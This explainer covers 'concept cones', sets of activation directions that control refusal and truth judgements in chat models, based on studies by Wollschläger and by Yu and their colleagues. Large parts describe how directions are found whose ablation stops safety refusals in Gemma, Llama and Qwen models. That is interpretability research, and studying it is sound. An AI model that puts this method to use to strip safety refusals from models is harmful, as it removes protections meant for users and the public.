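When they also instructed the models to refuse every request, however harmless, even five directions together did not reliably control refusal. Ablation had little effect on Llama. It changed Qwen's refusals but also made its answers less coherent. None of the directions they extracted for this behaviour would qualify even as a one-dimensional cone, although they did not use gradient descent to search for them.

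A list of directions is weaker than a cone because mixtures of the listed directions don't have to represent the concept. The five truth directions that Marks and Tegmark computed from different datasets are such a list. The imaginary model that refuses when either component exceeds 4 shows why mixtures need to be tested separately. Steering with α = 5 along either b₁ or b₂ makes the model refuse. Steering halfway between them with the same α adds only 3.5 to each component, and the model doesn't refuse.

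### How wide is a cone?

The central direction of a cone, (b₁ + … + b_N)/√N, weights every basis vector equally. Its cosine with each basis vector is 1/√N, and no direction in the cone is further from the centre than the basis vectors are. The cone's span is the subspace of all combinations of the basis vectors, including those with negative coefficients. The coefficients can have 2ᴺ patterns of signs, and each pattern covers an equal share of the directions in the span. The cone is the pattern with no negative coefficients, so it covers 1/2ᴺ of those directions.

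| Cone dimension | Angle from the centre to each basis vector | Share of the directions in the span | Average cosine between two random members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45° | 1/4 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 54.7° | 1/8 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 60° | 1/16 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 63.4° | 1/32 | 0.70 |

A cone takes up a tiny part of the activation space, but the directions in it can be far apart. In Gemma 2 9B, a five-dimensional cone spans only 5 of the 3,584 dimensions, so a random direction typically has a component of only √(5/3,584), or 0.037, in that span. Yet two directions in the cone can be as much as 90° apart, because its basis vectors are orthogonal.

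This width affects what researchers can conclude from the cone dimension. Suppose that every direction within 50° of a central direction controlled refusal, and no other direction did. This region would contain infinitely many working directions and extend into all 3,584 dimensions. But the search could find a cone of at most two dimensions, because the basis vectors of a two-dimensional cone are 45° from its centre, while those of a three-dimensional cone are 54.7° from its centre. If the region extended only 40° from its centre, even a two-dimensional cone wouldn't fit, and researchers would report a single direction. Cone dimension depends on how far the working region extends to each side, and it doesn't count all the dimensions that the region occupies.

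The choice of basis also matters more for a cone than for a subspace. Rotating b₁ and b₂ by 30° within their plane gives the same plane but a different cone, which excludes some of the old directions and includes some new ones. Two searches could therefore find the same plane but different cones. A cone may also not contain every direction that works. Wollschläger and colleagues say they can't rule out other regions that control refusal.

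A cone contains infinitely many directions, so researchers test a random sample. Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 directions uniformly at random from each cone. These directions are much more similar to one another than random directions in the whole space are, with an average cosine of 0.70 in a five-dimensional cone. The 256 results are therefore far from independent evidence.

Most directions sampled from a cone are closer to its centre than to its edges. In five dimensions, their average cosine is 0.84 with the central direction and 0.38 with any given basis vector. Yu and colleagues drew 64 sets of coefficients from a uniform distribution and rescaled the resulting vectors to length 1, which favours the centre even more. In five dimensions, this method picks directions at the centre about 56 times as often as directions at a basis vector. An average over such a sample can hide failures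 at the edges, where they are most likely. Wollschläger and colleagues observe that the basis vectors tend to stop working first, so they include these vectors separately in training.

### Removing one direction or all of them

In experiments on cones, researchers ablate one member at a time. Removing all of the members together is a different intervention, as the example with b₁ = (1, 0, 0), b₂ = (0, 1, 0) and r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) shows. Take the activation x = (2, −1, 3). Its component along r is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) = 0.4, so ablating r gives

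x − 0.4r = (2, −1, 3) − (0.24, 0.32, 0) = (1.76, −1.32, 3).

Removing the whole span of the cone means subtracting the components along both b₁ and b₂, which gives (0, 0, 3).

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| None | (2, −1, 3) |
| Ablate b₁ | (0, −1, 3) |
| Ablate b₂ | (2, 0, 3) |
| Ablate r | (1.76, −1.32, 3) |
| Remove the whole span | (0, 0, 3) |

Ablating r barely changes this activation because x is nearly at right angles to r. The part of x in the plane of the cone shrinks only from length 2.24 to 2.20, and the component along b₂ grows in magnitude, from −1 to −1.32. Ablating one member of a cone can therefore leave large components along the others.

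Wang and colleagues remove whole subspaces with a projection, which works even when the directions are not orthogonal. Ablating the directions one after the other removes the whole subspace only if they are orthogonal. Since r and b₁ are not, ablating r from x and then b₁ leaves (0, −1.32, 3), which still has a component in the plane.

If ablating each direction in a cone separately stops refusals, the model's refusals depend on each of those directions. If removing the cone's whole span stops refusals, the remaining activations are not enough to produce them, but some directions in the span may have played no part. Removing more dimensions is also more likely to cause damage. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on Qwen, answers began to lose coherence when ablation reached three dimensions.

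Yao and colleagues point out that ablating a direction has the same effect as ablating its opposite. If every member of a cone passes the ablation test, so does every member of the cone of opposite vectors. Only steering can show which of the two cones promotes refusal. Success rates under ablation therefore support only part of the claim that a cone controls a behaviour.

### Activations don't have to lie in the cone

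The activation x = (2, −1, 3) is not in the cone of b₁ and b₂ because it has a negative component along b₂ and a large component outside the plane. Researchers can still steer it or ablate r from it, since both operations work on any activation. A concept cone is a set of interventions, defined only by their effects on the model's behaviour. Wollschläger and colleagues treat whether the model ever uses the directions they find when it processes ordinary inputs as a separate question. For the same reason, a cone doesn't by itself show how a model arranges true and false statements, and Yu and colleagues note that their cones don't prove that truth has a nonlinear representation.

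Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, use the same term for something else. They study models that process images, and they do make a claim about activations. They approximate each activation a as a sum

a ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_c d_c,

where d₁, …, d_c are directions from a learned dictionary and no coefficient zᵢ is negative. Their concept cone is the set of all vectors that such sums can produce.

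Each dictionary direction in this cone stands for a different concept. If one represents red feathers and another a curved beak, a mixture of the two would describe a bird with both. In a refusal cone, every mixture is supposed to control refusal. The cones of Rocchi and colleagues also include zero, and their dictionary directions don't have to be orthogonal. A dictionary can therefore contain more directions than the space has dimensions, and its cone can even fill the space. For example, non-negative sums of three directions in a plane, each 120° from the next, reach every point of the plane. A cone with an orthonormal basis of N directions, however, covers only 1/2ᴺ of the directions in its span.

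Rocchi and colleagues use their cones to compare sparse autoencoders with concept bottleneck models, which score an image on a set of named concepts and then classify it from those scores. They measure how much of the bottleneck model's concept directions the autoencoder's cone can reproduce, and call this share coverage.

High coverage turned out to be a poor sign of quality. With the image model ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, a trained autoencoder had a coverage of 0.17 and an untrained one with random directions had 0.87. But the trained autoencoder explained 71% of the variance in the concept scores, and the random one explained 32%. Random directions spread across the space can approximate almost any vector, including ones that represent concepts, so Rocchi and colleagues combine coverage with other measures. None of these measures involves changing the model's behaviour, so a dictionary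 could do well on all of them even if steering along its directions had no effect.

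## How is a cone found by gradient search?

Wollschläger and colleagues devised the search to study refusal, and Yu and colleagues adapted it to true and false statements a few months later. The truth version is easier to follow because the model's answer is a single word. Both versions express the requirements on a direction as a number called the loss, which is low when the direction meets them. They then adjust the direction to lower the loss. To find a cone, researchers apply the same loss to many directions at once.

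### Three losses for one direction

Yu and colleagues use simple statements about cities, chemical elements and classes of animals. Without intervention, the models correctly answer "Yes" or "No" to nearly all of them. The researchers discard the scores for all other tokens, so the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" add to 1.

The first loss concerns steering. The researchers add a candidate direction v to the activations on false statements and compute

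L_add = −average of log P(Yes | v added), over the false statements.

If steering leaves the probability of "Yes" at 0.02, that statement contributes 3.9 to the average loss. At a probability of 0.5 it contributes 0.7, and at 0.98 only 0.02, so lowering the loss turns "No" into "Yes".

The second loss does the reverse. The researchers ablate v on true statements, where the model would normally answer "Yes", and compute

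L_ablate = −average of log(1 − P(Yes | v ablated)), over the true statements.

The third is the retain loss, which penalises side effects:

L_retain = average of KL(p₀ ‖ p_v), over everyday instructions.

Here p₀ and p_v are the model's probabilities without and with the intervention, over 30 tokens of each answer. If the model divides its probability between two tokens, a shift from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.72 and 0.28 gives a divergence of about 0.1. Yu and colleagues reject any cone with a basis vector whose divergence is above 0.1.

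The search minimises a weighted sum of the three:

L = w₁L_add + w₂L_ablate + w₃L_retain

Each loss rules out a different kind of useless direction. Without L_add, the search could return a direction that the model needs for a correct "Yes" but that can't produce a "Yes" when added, such as one that carries the city's name. Without L_ablate, it could return a direction that forces a "Yes" when added but plays no part in the model's ordinary answers. Without L_retain, it could return a direction that the model needs for almost everything, so that ablating it ruins the "Yes" along with all other output.

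Discarding the other tokens makes this last risk worse. Suppose ablation damages a model so badly that it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.1%, "No" 0.3%, and meaningless tokens the remaining 99.6%. Once the researchers discard everything except "Yes" and "No", the model appears to answer "No" with 75% probability, and the damage counts as a successful flip. Only the retain loss discourages such damage.

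Wollschläger and colleagues tested how much the loss weights matter for refusal. In a Llama 3 model, the balance between the first two losses made little difference over a wide range, but dropping either loss gave a much worse direction. In a Qwen2.5 model, increasing the weight of the retain loss reduced side effects with little reduction in the direction's effectiveness, up to a point beyond which the direction largely stopped working.

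The losses cover only part of the definition of a concept cone. Monotonic scaling requires the effect to grow steadily with the strength α, but Wollschläger and colleagues train at one fixed strength and check other strengths afterwards. They also compute the retain loss only under ablation, so the search doesn't penalise side effects of steering.

A more serious gap in the truth version is that none of the three losses can distinguish truth from a readiness to say "Yes". Steering always has to produce "Yes" and ablation "No", so a direction for agreeing with the user would do just as well, as long as removing it didn't change everyday answers. Adding questions such as "Is this statement false?", where a true statement calls for "No", would separate the two. Yu and colleagues tried "true" and "false" as the two answers and found no significant difference. When they allowed all tokens, the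 models sometimes answered "Sí" or "Nein" after an intervention. These results suggest that the directions aren't tied to one English word, but they don't rule out a direction for agreement, since "true" and "Sí" are also ways of agreeing.

### What happens in each step

The search for a single direction starts from a random vector v. Each step moves v against the gradient of the loss and rescales it to length 1:

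v ← v − η∇L

v ← v / |v|

The gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss rises as each entry of v increases, and η is a small number that sets the step size.

A toy model with three dimensions shows what this does. Let "Lima is in France" have the activation (0, 2, 3) and "Paris is in France" the activation (5, 4, 1), and let later layers answer "Yes" with probability σ(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ − 4). They ignore the third number, which tracks the city. Without intervention, the probability of "Yes" is 8% for the false statement and 90% for the true one. We start the search at (0, 0, 1), steer the false statement with α = 5, and use only the steering loss, with η = 0.1:

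| Steps taken | Direction v | Probability of "Yes" after steering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 1) | 8% |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.33, 0.91) | 42% |
| 5 | (0.48, 0.64, 0.60) | 83% |

The vector moves towards (0.6, 0.8, 0), the direction that the later layers respond to. After five steps it still has a third entry of 0.60, left over from the random start. The gradient of the steering loss has no third entry, so the vector's third entry shrinks only when the search restores the length to 1. The retain loss would reduce it only if the city number affected the model's answers to everyday instructions. Although we didn't train the direction for ablation, ablating it from "Paris is in France" lowers the probability of "Yes" from 90% to 10%.

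A direction found by gradient search can contain components unrelated to the concept because they don't increase the loss. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that many geometrically distinct vectors have the same effect on a model's output, so a low loss does not determine a unique vector.

The difference in means is much less arbitrary. It also minimises a loss, as *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) proves. Let h⁺ and h⁻ be the activations for a pair of inputs with and without the concept. The loss is the average of |h⁺ − h⁻ − v|², and setting its derivative to zero gives

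v = average of (h⁺ − h⁻).

This loss doesn't include the model's output, and it has exactly one minimum, which a researcher can calculate without a search. The result also stabilizes quickly as data is added. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared vectors from small samples with vectors from 500 pairs of activations. On most of its 36 datasets, 150 pairs were enough for a cosine similarity above 0.95. A gradient search isn't stable in this way, because a different random start can lead to a different direction.

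### From one direction to a cone

To find a cone with N dimensions, Wollschläger and colleagues adjust N basis vectors together. Yu and colleagues use the same procedure with their own losses:

1. Start with N random basis vectors b₁, …, b_N.
2. Take a small batch of statements and everyday instructions.
3. Draw random directions r from the cone, compute the loss L for each, and average the results.
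4. Compute L for each basis vector separately, average these results too, and add the two averages.
5. Move all the basis vectors a small step against the gradient of this sum.
6. Make the basis vectors orthonormal again, and return to step 2.

The quantity that the search minimises is

L_cone = average of L(r) over the sampled directions + (L(b₁) + … + L(b_N)) / N.

The first term is there because a cone's mixtures can fail even when its basis vectors work, as in the imaginary model that refuses when either component exceeds 4. A search that tested only the basis vectors would accept such a cone.

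Each sampled direction is a mixture r = s₁b₁ + … + s_N b_N, where the coefficients sᵢ are non-negative and their squares add up to 1. If the loss falls when r moves a little along some vector g, the gradient step moves every basis vector along g in proportion to its coefficient. A sample close to b₁ therefore mainly adjusts b₁, while a sample at the centre moves all the basis vectors by the same amount. If one direction in the model worked much better than any other, these updates would draw all the basis vectors towards it, but Step 6 prevents them from collapsing into a single direction.

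The second term is there because the basis vectors are the edges of the cone and tend to fail first. Random samples seldom come near them when N is large. In two dimensions, 44% of evenly sampled directions lie within 20° of a basis vector, but in five dimensions fewer than 3% do. With 16 samples per round, the number Yu and colleagues give for training, about two-thirds of rounds in five dimensions would include no direction that close. The basis vectors could then stop working with little effect on the average. Wollschläger and colleagues report that the separate term makes training more stable and improves the weakest directions in the cone.

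### How to sample evenly

A straightforward way to draw a random mixture is to choose non-negative coefficients that add up to 1 (a convex combination) and rescale the result to length 1. The rescaling is unavoidable because ablation depends only on a vector's direction, but Wollschläger and colleagues point out that it makes the sampling uneven.

A two-dimensional example shows why samples crowd near the basis vectors. Let the coefficients be t and 1 − t, with t drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The direction turns by 11.3° when t rises from 0.5 to 0.6, but by only 6.3° when t rises from 0.9 to 1. Each interval contains a tenth of the samples, so they are denser near the basis vector than near the centre. The density at a basis vector is twice that at the centre, and in five dimensions it is 56 times as high.

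Wollschläger and colleagues draw the coefficients evenly from all lists of N non-negative numbers whose squares add up to 1. In two dimensions, this means picking a random angle between 0° and 90°. In more dimensions, a researcher can draw N numbers from a normal distribution, drop any minus signs and rescale the list to length 1. The resulting direction already has length 1 because the basis vectors are orthonormal.

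Samples need to cover the cone evenly because the first term of the loss is an average over the cone. If most samples came from one part, the search could lower the average by improving mainly that part. When Yu and colleagues test a finished cone, they sample more heavily near the centre, so the test checks the edges less thoroughly than the training procedure they adopted.

### Restoring the right angles

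After a gradient step, the basis vectors generally no longer have length 1 or are at right angles to one another. The researchers restore both properties with the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which goes through the vectors in order. It rescales the first vector to length 1, then subtracts from each later vector its components along all the earlier ones and rescales the result to length 1.

Suppose a gradient step changes the basis vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) to (1.1, 0, 0) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.6). Rescaling the first vector to length 1 gives (1, 0, 0) again. The second has a component of 0.1 along the first, and subtracting it leaves (0, 0.8, 0.6), which already has length 1. The new basis is therefore (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.8, 0.6). The second vector has turned by 37° into the third dimension but has lost its movement towards the first.

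This procedure leaves the first vector in the direction that the gradient step gave it, but adjusts each later vector to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones. The order of the basis vectors can therefore affect which cone the search finds, so a difference between b₁ and b₅ may not reflect anything in the model. *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering* (2026), which uses several steering vectors at once to make a model's answers more varied, instead keeps them orthogonal with a polar retraction. This operation moves all the vectors together to the nearest orthogonal set, so their order makes no difference.

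### Which layer and which token?

To choose the layer at which to add the direction, Yu and colleagues trained a one-dimensional cone at every layer of several Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models, for each of the last five token positions. Interventions worked best at the last token and at 60 to 75% of the model's depth (roughly layers 25 to 32 in Gemma 2 9B). Their effect dropped sharply in the very last layers. Yu and colleagues then searched for larger cones only in the 60 to 75% range.

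The definition partly justifies this shortcut. Every basis vector of a cone has to work on its own, so a layer with no working direction can't contain a cone of any dimension. But the layer where the best single direction works best may not have the widest cone, and a scan with single directions can't show whether it does.

The same range may not work for other concepts either. In Llama 3.3 70B, *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) found that steering towards a professional tone worked best at layer 5 and steering towards hedging at layer 44. Those experiments didn't use gradient search, but they suggest researchers need to repeat the scan for each concept.

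Yu and colleagues also leave unclear what their scan varied. In one passage they say that ablation acts at the chosen layer, and in another that it acts at every layer. If it acts at every layer, the choice of layer affects only the steering half of the training. They also say that ablation and steering both act on all token positions, so it is unclear what they changed when they compared the last five tokens. Their finding that truth directions work best in the middle to later layers fits earlier work, but anyone repeating the experiment would have to settle these details first.

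### Choosing a finished cone

The loss fluctuates from one batch to the next, so the basis from the final step isn't necessarily the best. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore search the bases from the last 20 steps for one in which every vector controls refusal effectively. They judge this by the criteria Arditi and colleagues used to select their refusal direction. If no basis qualifies, they take the one whose sampled directions work best under ablation.

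With this fallback, the search always returns a cone of the size the researchers asked for, even if some of its basis vectors fail. A "five-dimensional cone" may therefore be a set of five basis vectors that doesn't fully meet the definition. Evidence for its dimension has to come from testing the directions afterwards, especially the weakest ones.

Researchers run a separate search for each number of dimensions, so a three-dimensional cone is not the two-dimensional one with a vector added, and the two may have no direction in common. Comparing the cones is a useful way to check the search. If every direction in a five-dimensional cone works, removing one basis vector leaves a four-dimensional cone in which every direction works too. If the search finds a four-dimensional cone that performs worse than the five-dimensional one, as happened in one of the Qwen models that Yu and colleagues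 tested, it must have missed a better four-dimensional cone, unless the difference comes from the sampling in the test.

A failed search is weak evidence that no cone exists. Yu and colleagues searched for a sentiment cone using sentences from film reviews and found nothing meaningful. But other research has steered sentiment with single directions, and a single direction is a one-dimensional cone, so the search probably failed because of the losses, data or settings they used.

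### Testing with fresh directions

The search computes the loss on only some of the directions in a cone, so researchers test the finished cone on newly drawn directions, 256 for refusal and 64 for truth.

The number of samples limits how small a defect the test can find. Suppose 1% of a cone's directions don't work. A uniform random sample of 64 directions would miss all the failing ones 53% of the time, and a sample of 256 would miss them 8% of the time. Also testing each basis vector separately would help catch failures at the cone's edges, and would take only N extra tests.

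Testing a cone on new directions also doesn't replace testing it on new statements. Wollschläger and colleagues measure refusal on prompts from a separate benchmark. Yu and colleagues name three sets of statements but don't describe a division between training and test statements, so some of their cones' success may come from testing on statements that the search had already used.

### How the targets shape the cone

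Every search needs target outputs that the interventions should produce. For truth, these are the words "Yes" and "No", along with the model's normal answers to everyday instructions. Refusal has no one-word answer, so Wollschläger and colleagues needed example texts for each model. They generated these by steering with the difference-in-means direction and by ablating it, then trained new directions to make the model write the same texts. They also searched at the layer where they had found the difference in means, and set the steering strength to that vector's length.

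Although the search for refusal cones starts from random points, its results still depend partly on the difference in means, because it rewards directions that reproduce the effects of that direction. It can find other directions that do this, including ones at right angles to the original. But it penalises a direction that makes the model refuse in other words or for another reason, because the resulting text doesn't match the target. Wollschläger and colleagues note that targets from other sources would also work, as long as they reliably change the behaviour.

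The search can't begin without a source of target outputs. Yu and colleagues wanted to find a cone for toxic language and first needed a single direction they could use to make a model produce it. Ablating the difference in means stopped outright refusals, but the model still avoided toxic output. Ablating a second direction, which they computed by comparing two models, made the text unintelligible. Without good targets, they couldn't train a valid cone. The truth experiments don't need an existing direction, because the researchers can write the targets, "Yes" and "No", themselves.

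In both versions, all the basis vectors share the same targets, so the loss rewards b₁ and b₂ for the same change in the output. Apart from the right angle between them, nothing in the loss would make them represent different aspects of the concept. Both would receive full credit for a "Yes" whether one worked through the model's knowledge of geography and the other through its general tendency to agree, or both worked through the same later computation.

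Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that shared targets may limit how well their search captures distinct mechanisms. They suggest using more varied targets, or replacing the fixed texts with a judge that scores whether the model refused, regardless of wording. They also tried an extra loss that penalises a direction if ablating it changes how strongly the model expresses another one. The basic cone search lacks this penalty, so its results don't show whether the basis vectors use distinct mechanisms.

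## What have the experiments found?

Wollschläger and colleagues searched for refusal cones in seven chat models, and Yu and colleagues searched for truth cones in five. So far, no one appears to have published a cone found by gradient search for any other concept, so most of the evidence comes from these two studies. Wollschläger and colleagues presented their study at ICML, a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference, in 2025.

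### Refusal cones in seven models

The seven models were Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, Llama 3 with 8 billion, and Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion. Wollschläger and colleagues trained the cones on 1,184 harmful and 1,184 harmless instructions, and tested them on a separate benchmark. They drew 256 directions from each cone, ablated them one at a time, and had another model judge the answers. This gave each cone 256 success rates. The lowest rates matter most because the definition of a cone requires every direction in it to work.

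Wollschläger and colleagues report refusal cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. The weakest directions performed considerably worse as the dimension rose, and in the Qwen2.5 family this decline began at lower dimensions in the smaller models.

Whether all seven models have five-dimensional cones depends on how many failures one accepts. In Gemma 2 2B, the weakest directions become much less effective at five dimensions, and Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that this model doesn't support a cone that large. Under the strict definition, its largest known refusal cone has four dimensions.

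A second experiment on Gemma 2 2B also suggests a maximum of four dimensions. For each test prompt, Wollschläger and colleagues drew several directions from a cone and kept the result of whichever worked best. The success rate rose with the cone's dimension up to four and then levelled off. They think the search couldn't find a fifth basis vector that preserved the required properties, and they take this as a sign that the model has no larger cone. The search could also have missed such a vector, since they report no other method that looked for one and failed.

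The researchers compared the four-dimensional cone with a single optimised direction. To give the single direction as many attempts as the cone, they had the model choose its words more randomly. The cone did better with few attempts, but its advantage disappeared with many. Different directions therefore succeed on somewhat different prompts, though we can't tell from this whether they work through separate mechanisms.

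Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that larger models have higher-dimensional cones because their residual streams are larger, with 5,120 dimensions in the largest Qwen2.5 model and 1,536 in the smallest. The size of the residual stream alone can't be the reason, because even 1,536 dimensions leave plenty of room for five orthogonal directions. It might matter indirectly, if a model with fewer dimensions has to pack its other features closer to the directions that control refusal. The larger Qwen2.5 models also differ in capability, and four models from one family aren't enough to tell which difference is responsible. On the project page from TUM, the university where most of them worked, the researchers say only that cone dimension "appears to be related" to model size.

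Steering was an easier test to pass than ablation. When the researchers added directions from the Qwen2.5 cones while the models processed harmless instructions, nearly all the directions caused refusals, even in the larger cones. Steering is the weaker test of a cone because half of all directions have a positive component along any given read-out direction. The ablation results, rather than the steering results, limit the reported dimensions.

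The definition also requires refusals to become more likely as the steering strength α grows. Wollschläger and colleagues show this for cones in Gemma 2 2B, using the mean and spread across 64 sampled directions at each strength. Their result suggests that a typical direction has this property, but the average can rise steadily even if a few directions don't follow the trend.

### Side effects of a single refusal direction

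Besides cones, Wollschläger and colleagues trained one refusal direction per model and compared it with the difference in means. Ablating either direction reduced refusals about equally well, with success rates no more than 2.3 percentage points apart in any model. The optimised direction did less damage to the models' scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether a model repeats common human misconceptions:

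| Model | No intervention | Difference in means ablated | Optimised direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

On average, ablating the difference in means lowered scores by 5.6 points, while ablating the optimised direction lowered them by 3.1. The gap was large in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B but close to zero in Qwen2.5 3B. The retain loss probably explains the smaller drop, since the difference in means is computed without such a penalty.

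Scores on three other benchmarks, covering science questions, school mathematics and general knowledge, changed much less. Wollschläger and colleagues compare the optimised direction with the difference in means on these benchmarks for six of the seven models. The optimised direction changed the score more in only three of the 18 comparisons, and two of those three changes were improvements. The comparison leaves out Qwen2.5 3B, whose scores appear in a longer table. In that model, the optimised direction lowered the science score by 1.2 points, against 0.1 for the difference in means, and the mathematics score by 1.7 points, against 0.9. The optimised direction usually has fewer side effects, but not in every model or on every task.

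Steering can also make a model refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. The researchers tested this in Gemma 2 2B by adding each direction at a range of strengths. At the same rate of mistaken refusals, the optimised direction made the model refuse at least as many harmful requests as the difference in means did. The training loss doesn't penalise side effects of steering, so this result wasn't guaranteed.

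All these measurements concern single directions. Wollschläger and colleagues report no benchmark scores for directions drawn from their cones, although the definition requires every direction in a cone to leave behaviour on harmless inputs intact. They also train cones with the retain loss, but many directions in a cone have to satisfy it at once, and those near the edges may well do more damage than a single direction selected as the best.

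### Truth cones in five models

Yu and colleagues report success rates for cones with one to five dimensions:

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 98.6% | 45.1% | 67.2% | 78.9% | 65.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 97.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100% | 100% | 53.7% | 43.1% | 27.1% |

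The success rate is the share of correctly answered statements that the model gets wrong after a direction is ablated. Steering is part of the training loss, but the table doesn't include it. Each number is an average over directions sampled from a cone, so it can hide weak ones. A score of 100%, however, means that every sampled direction flipped every answer, at least up to rounding.

On this evidence, Qwen2.5 7B has the clearest truth cone, followed closely by Gemma 2 9B. Gemma 2 2B supports two dimensions, but its success rate drops by almost half at three. The same model supported four dimensions for refusal, so cone dimension seems to depend on the concept as well as the model. But the two studies used different losses and measures of success, so this comparison is rough.

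In Yu and colleagues' table, no cone of two or more dimensions beats the one-dimensional result for the same model, so the table doesn't support their claim that a higher dimension "generally improves" how models respond to truth interventions. It does support their more modest claim that one can add dimensions in the larger models with little or no loss.

They attribute the decline in small models to extra basis vectors that pick up unrelated features. The decline could also occur because the basis vectors are at right angles to each other. This pushes the edges of a larger cone further from its centre, where directions may stop working even if no other feature interferes.

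Model size could also matter because smaller models may represent truth less strongly. Bao and colleagues (2025) found that some language models have no consistent truth direction, and that more capable models represent truth more strongly. Yu and colleagues also found weaker separation between true and false statements in their smaller models. But the lack of a usable truth direction can't explain the results for Gemma 2 2B, where one- and two-dimensional cones both reached 100%.

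The scores for Qwen2.5 3B probably reflect the search more than the model. They fall to 45.1% at two dimensions and climb back to 78.9% at four. A good four-dimensional cone with basis vectors b₁ to b₄ should contain a good two-dimensional one. For example, the vectors

(b₁ + b₂)/√2 and (b₃ + b₄)/√2

are orthogonal and both lie in the larger cone. All their non-negative combinations do too, and none is more than 45° from its centre, whereas the original basis vectors are 60° away. If failures are most common near the edges, this smaller cone should do at least as well as the average of 78.9%. The search at two dimensions evidently missed it. Yu and colleagues report one cone for each model and dimension, so we can't tell how much the other scores would change with a different random start.

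To assess side effects, the researchers measured how much ablation changed the models' answers to 200 everyday instructions. The average KL divergence was between 0.026 and 0.045 in four models. These low averages are reassuring, but they partly result from the rule of rejecting any cone with a basis vector above 0.1. The researchers give no figure for Qwen2.5 3B and don't report how the divergence varies with the cone's dimension, so we can't tell from the table whether five-dimensional cones have more side effects than single directions.

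Some of the labels are also unclear. The first column of the success table is marked "DIM", for difference in means, although the text describes a search that trains one-dimensional cones. If the numbers come from the difference in means, then going from one dimension to two also changes the method. The limitations section lists model sizes from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, but the table includes models with 9 and 14 billion. These problems don't invalidate the main result, but they make small differences between the numbers hard to interpret.

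### Truth, or the answer "Yes"?

The training losses can't distinguish a direction for truth from one that simply makes the model answer "Yes". The tests that Yu and colleagues ran can't either, because "Yes" always meant that a statement was true. If a researcher reversed the instruction and asked for "No" when a statement is true and "Yes" when it is false, the two kinds of direction should behave differently:

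| Intervention | Direction for truth | Direction for "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Normal instruction: ablate on a true statement | "Yes" becomes "No" | "Yes" becomes "No" |
| Normal instruction: steer on a false statement | "No" becomes "Yes" | "No" becomes "Yes" |
| Reversed instruction: ablate on a true statement | "No" becomes "Yes" | Answer stays "No" |
| Reversed instruction: steer on a false statement | "Yes" becomes "No" | Answer stays "Yes" |

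Yu and colleagues tested only the normal instruction. They list four versions of the prompt, all of which pair "Yes" with a true statement, explicitly or by implication. Adding negated statements such as "Paris is not in Peru" wouldn't change this pairing, because the correct answer to a true negated statement is still "Yes".

The location of the strongest effect is also consistent with both explanations. Interventions worked best at the final token of the prompt, in the middle to later layers. By that point the model has processed the whole statement and is about to answer, so its activation could plausibly hold a judgement about the statement, a prepared answer, or both. The low KL divergence doesn't distinguish between the explanations either. Everyday instructions rarely call for a "Yes" or a "No", so removing a direction for "Yes" might barely change the model's responses to them.

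If the directions control the model's answer instead of its judgement, the five-dimensional cones are still real. They would show that many directions can switch a model's answer between two words, which is less surprising than many directions for truth. The reversed instruction would be easy to test because it needs no new training. Until someone tests it, it remains uncertain which concept the cones control, and the name "truth cone" describes only the statements that Yu and colleagues used.

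### Cosines far below chance

Yu and colleagues also compared the cones with the difference-in-means direction for truth. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between this direction and the first basis vector was 0.12 to 0.23, depending on the cone's dimension. For all the other basis vectors, it was smaller than 10⁻⁸. Yu and colleagues conclude that the difference in means captures only one facet of truth, and that the remaining basis vectors encode additional, orthogonal structure.

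The cosines reported for Gemma 2 9B are too small to be explained by chance. The chance level for this model is 0.017, millions of times larger than the reported values. A random direction has a cosine within 10⁻⁸ of zero with a given vector about once in two million tries, yet all ten of the later basis vectors, from four separately trained cones, had cosines that small.

Most likely, some step in the calculation made these vectors orthogonal to the difference in means, though this is inferred from the printed values. When a computer makes two vectors orthogonal in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, rounding leaves a cosine of about 10⁻⁹ that tends to be a whole multiple of some power of two. Eight of the ten values that Yu and colleagues print for Gemma 2 9B are multiples of 2⁻³³ (about 1.16 × 10⁻¹⁰) to the three digits given, and the other two are off by less than one unit in the last digit.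 The values in their second table of cosines are equally small but don't show this pattern. That table is labeled "Qwen-2.5-9B", a model that isn't among the five they tested.

As Yu and colleagues describe it, the search makes the basis vectors orthogonal only to one another, with no step that makes any of them orthogonal to the difference in means. That constraint could have entered in at least two ways. The program may have removed the difference-in-means component from every basis vector after the first. Wollschläger and colleagues used a similar constraint in a separate search for a single refusal direction orthogonal to the difference in means. Alternatively, the researchers may have rotated the basis before computing the cosines, so that the first vector contained everything the cone's span shared with the difference in means. The other vectors would then automatically be orthogonal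 to the difference in means. Yu and colleagues promise to publish their code, which would settle the question, but their paper doesn't link to it.

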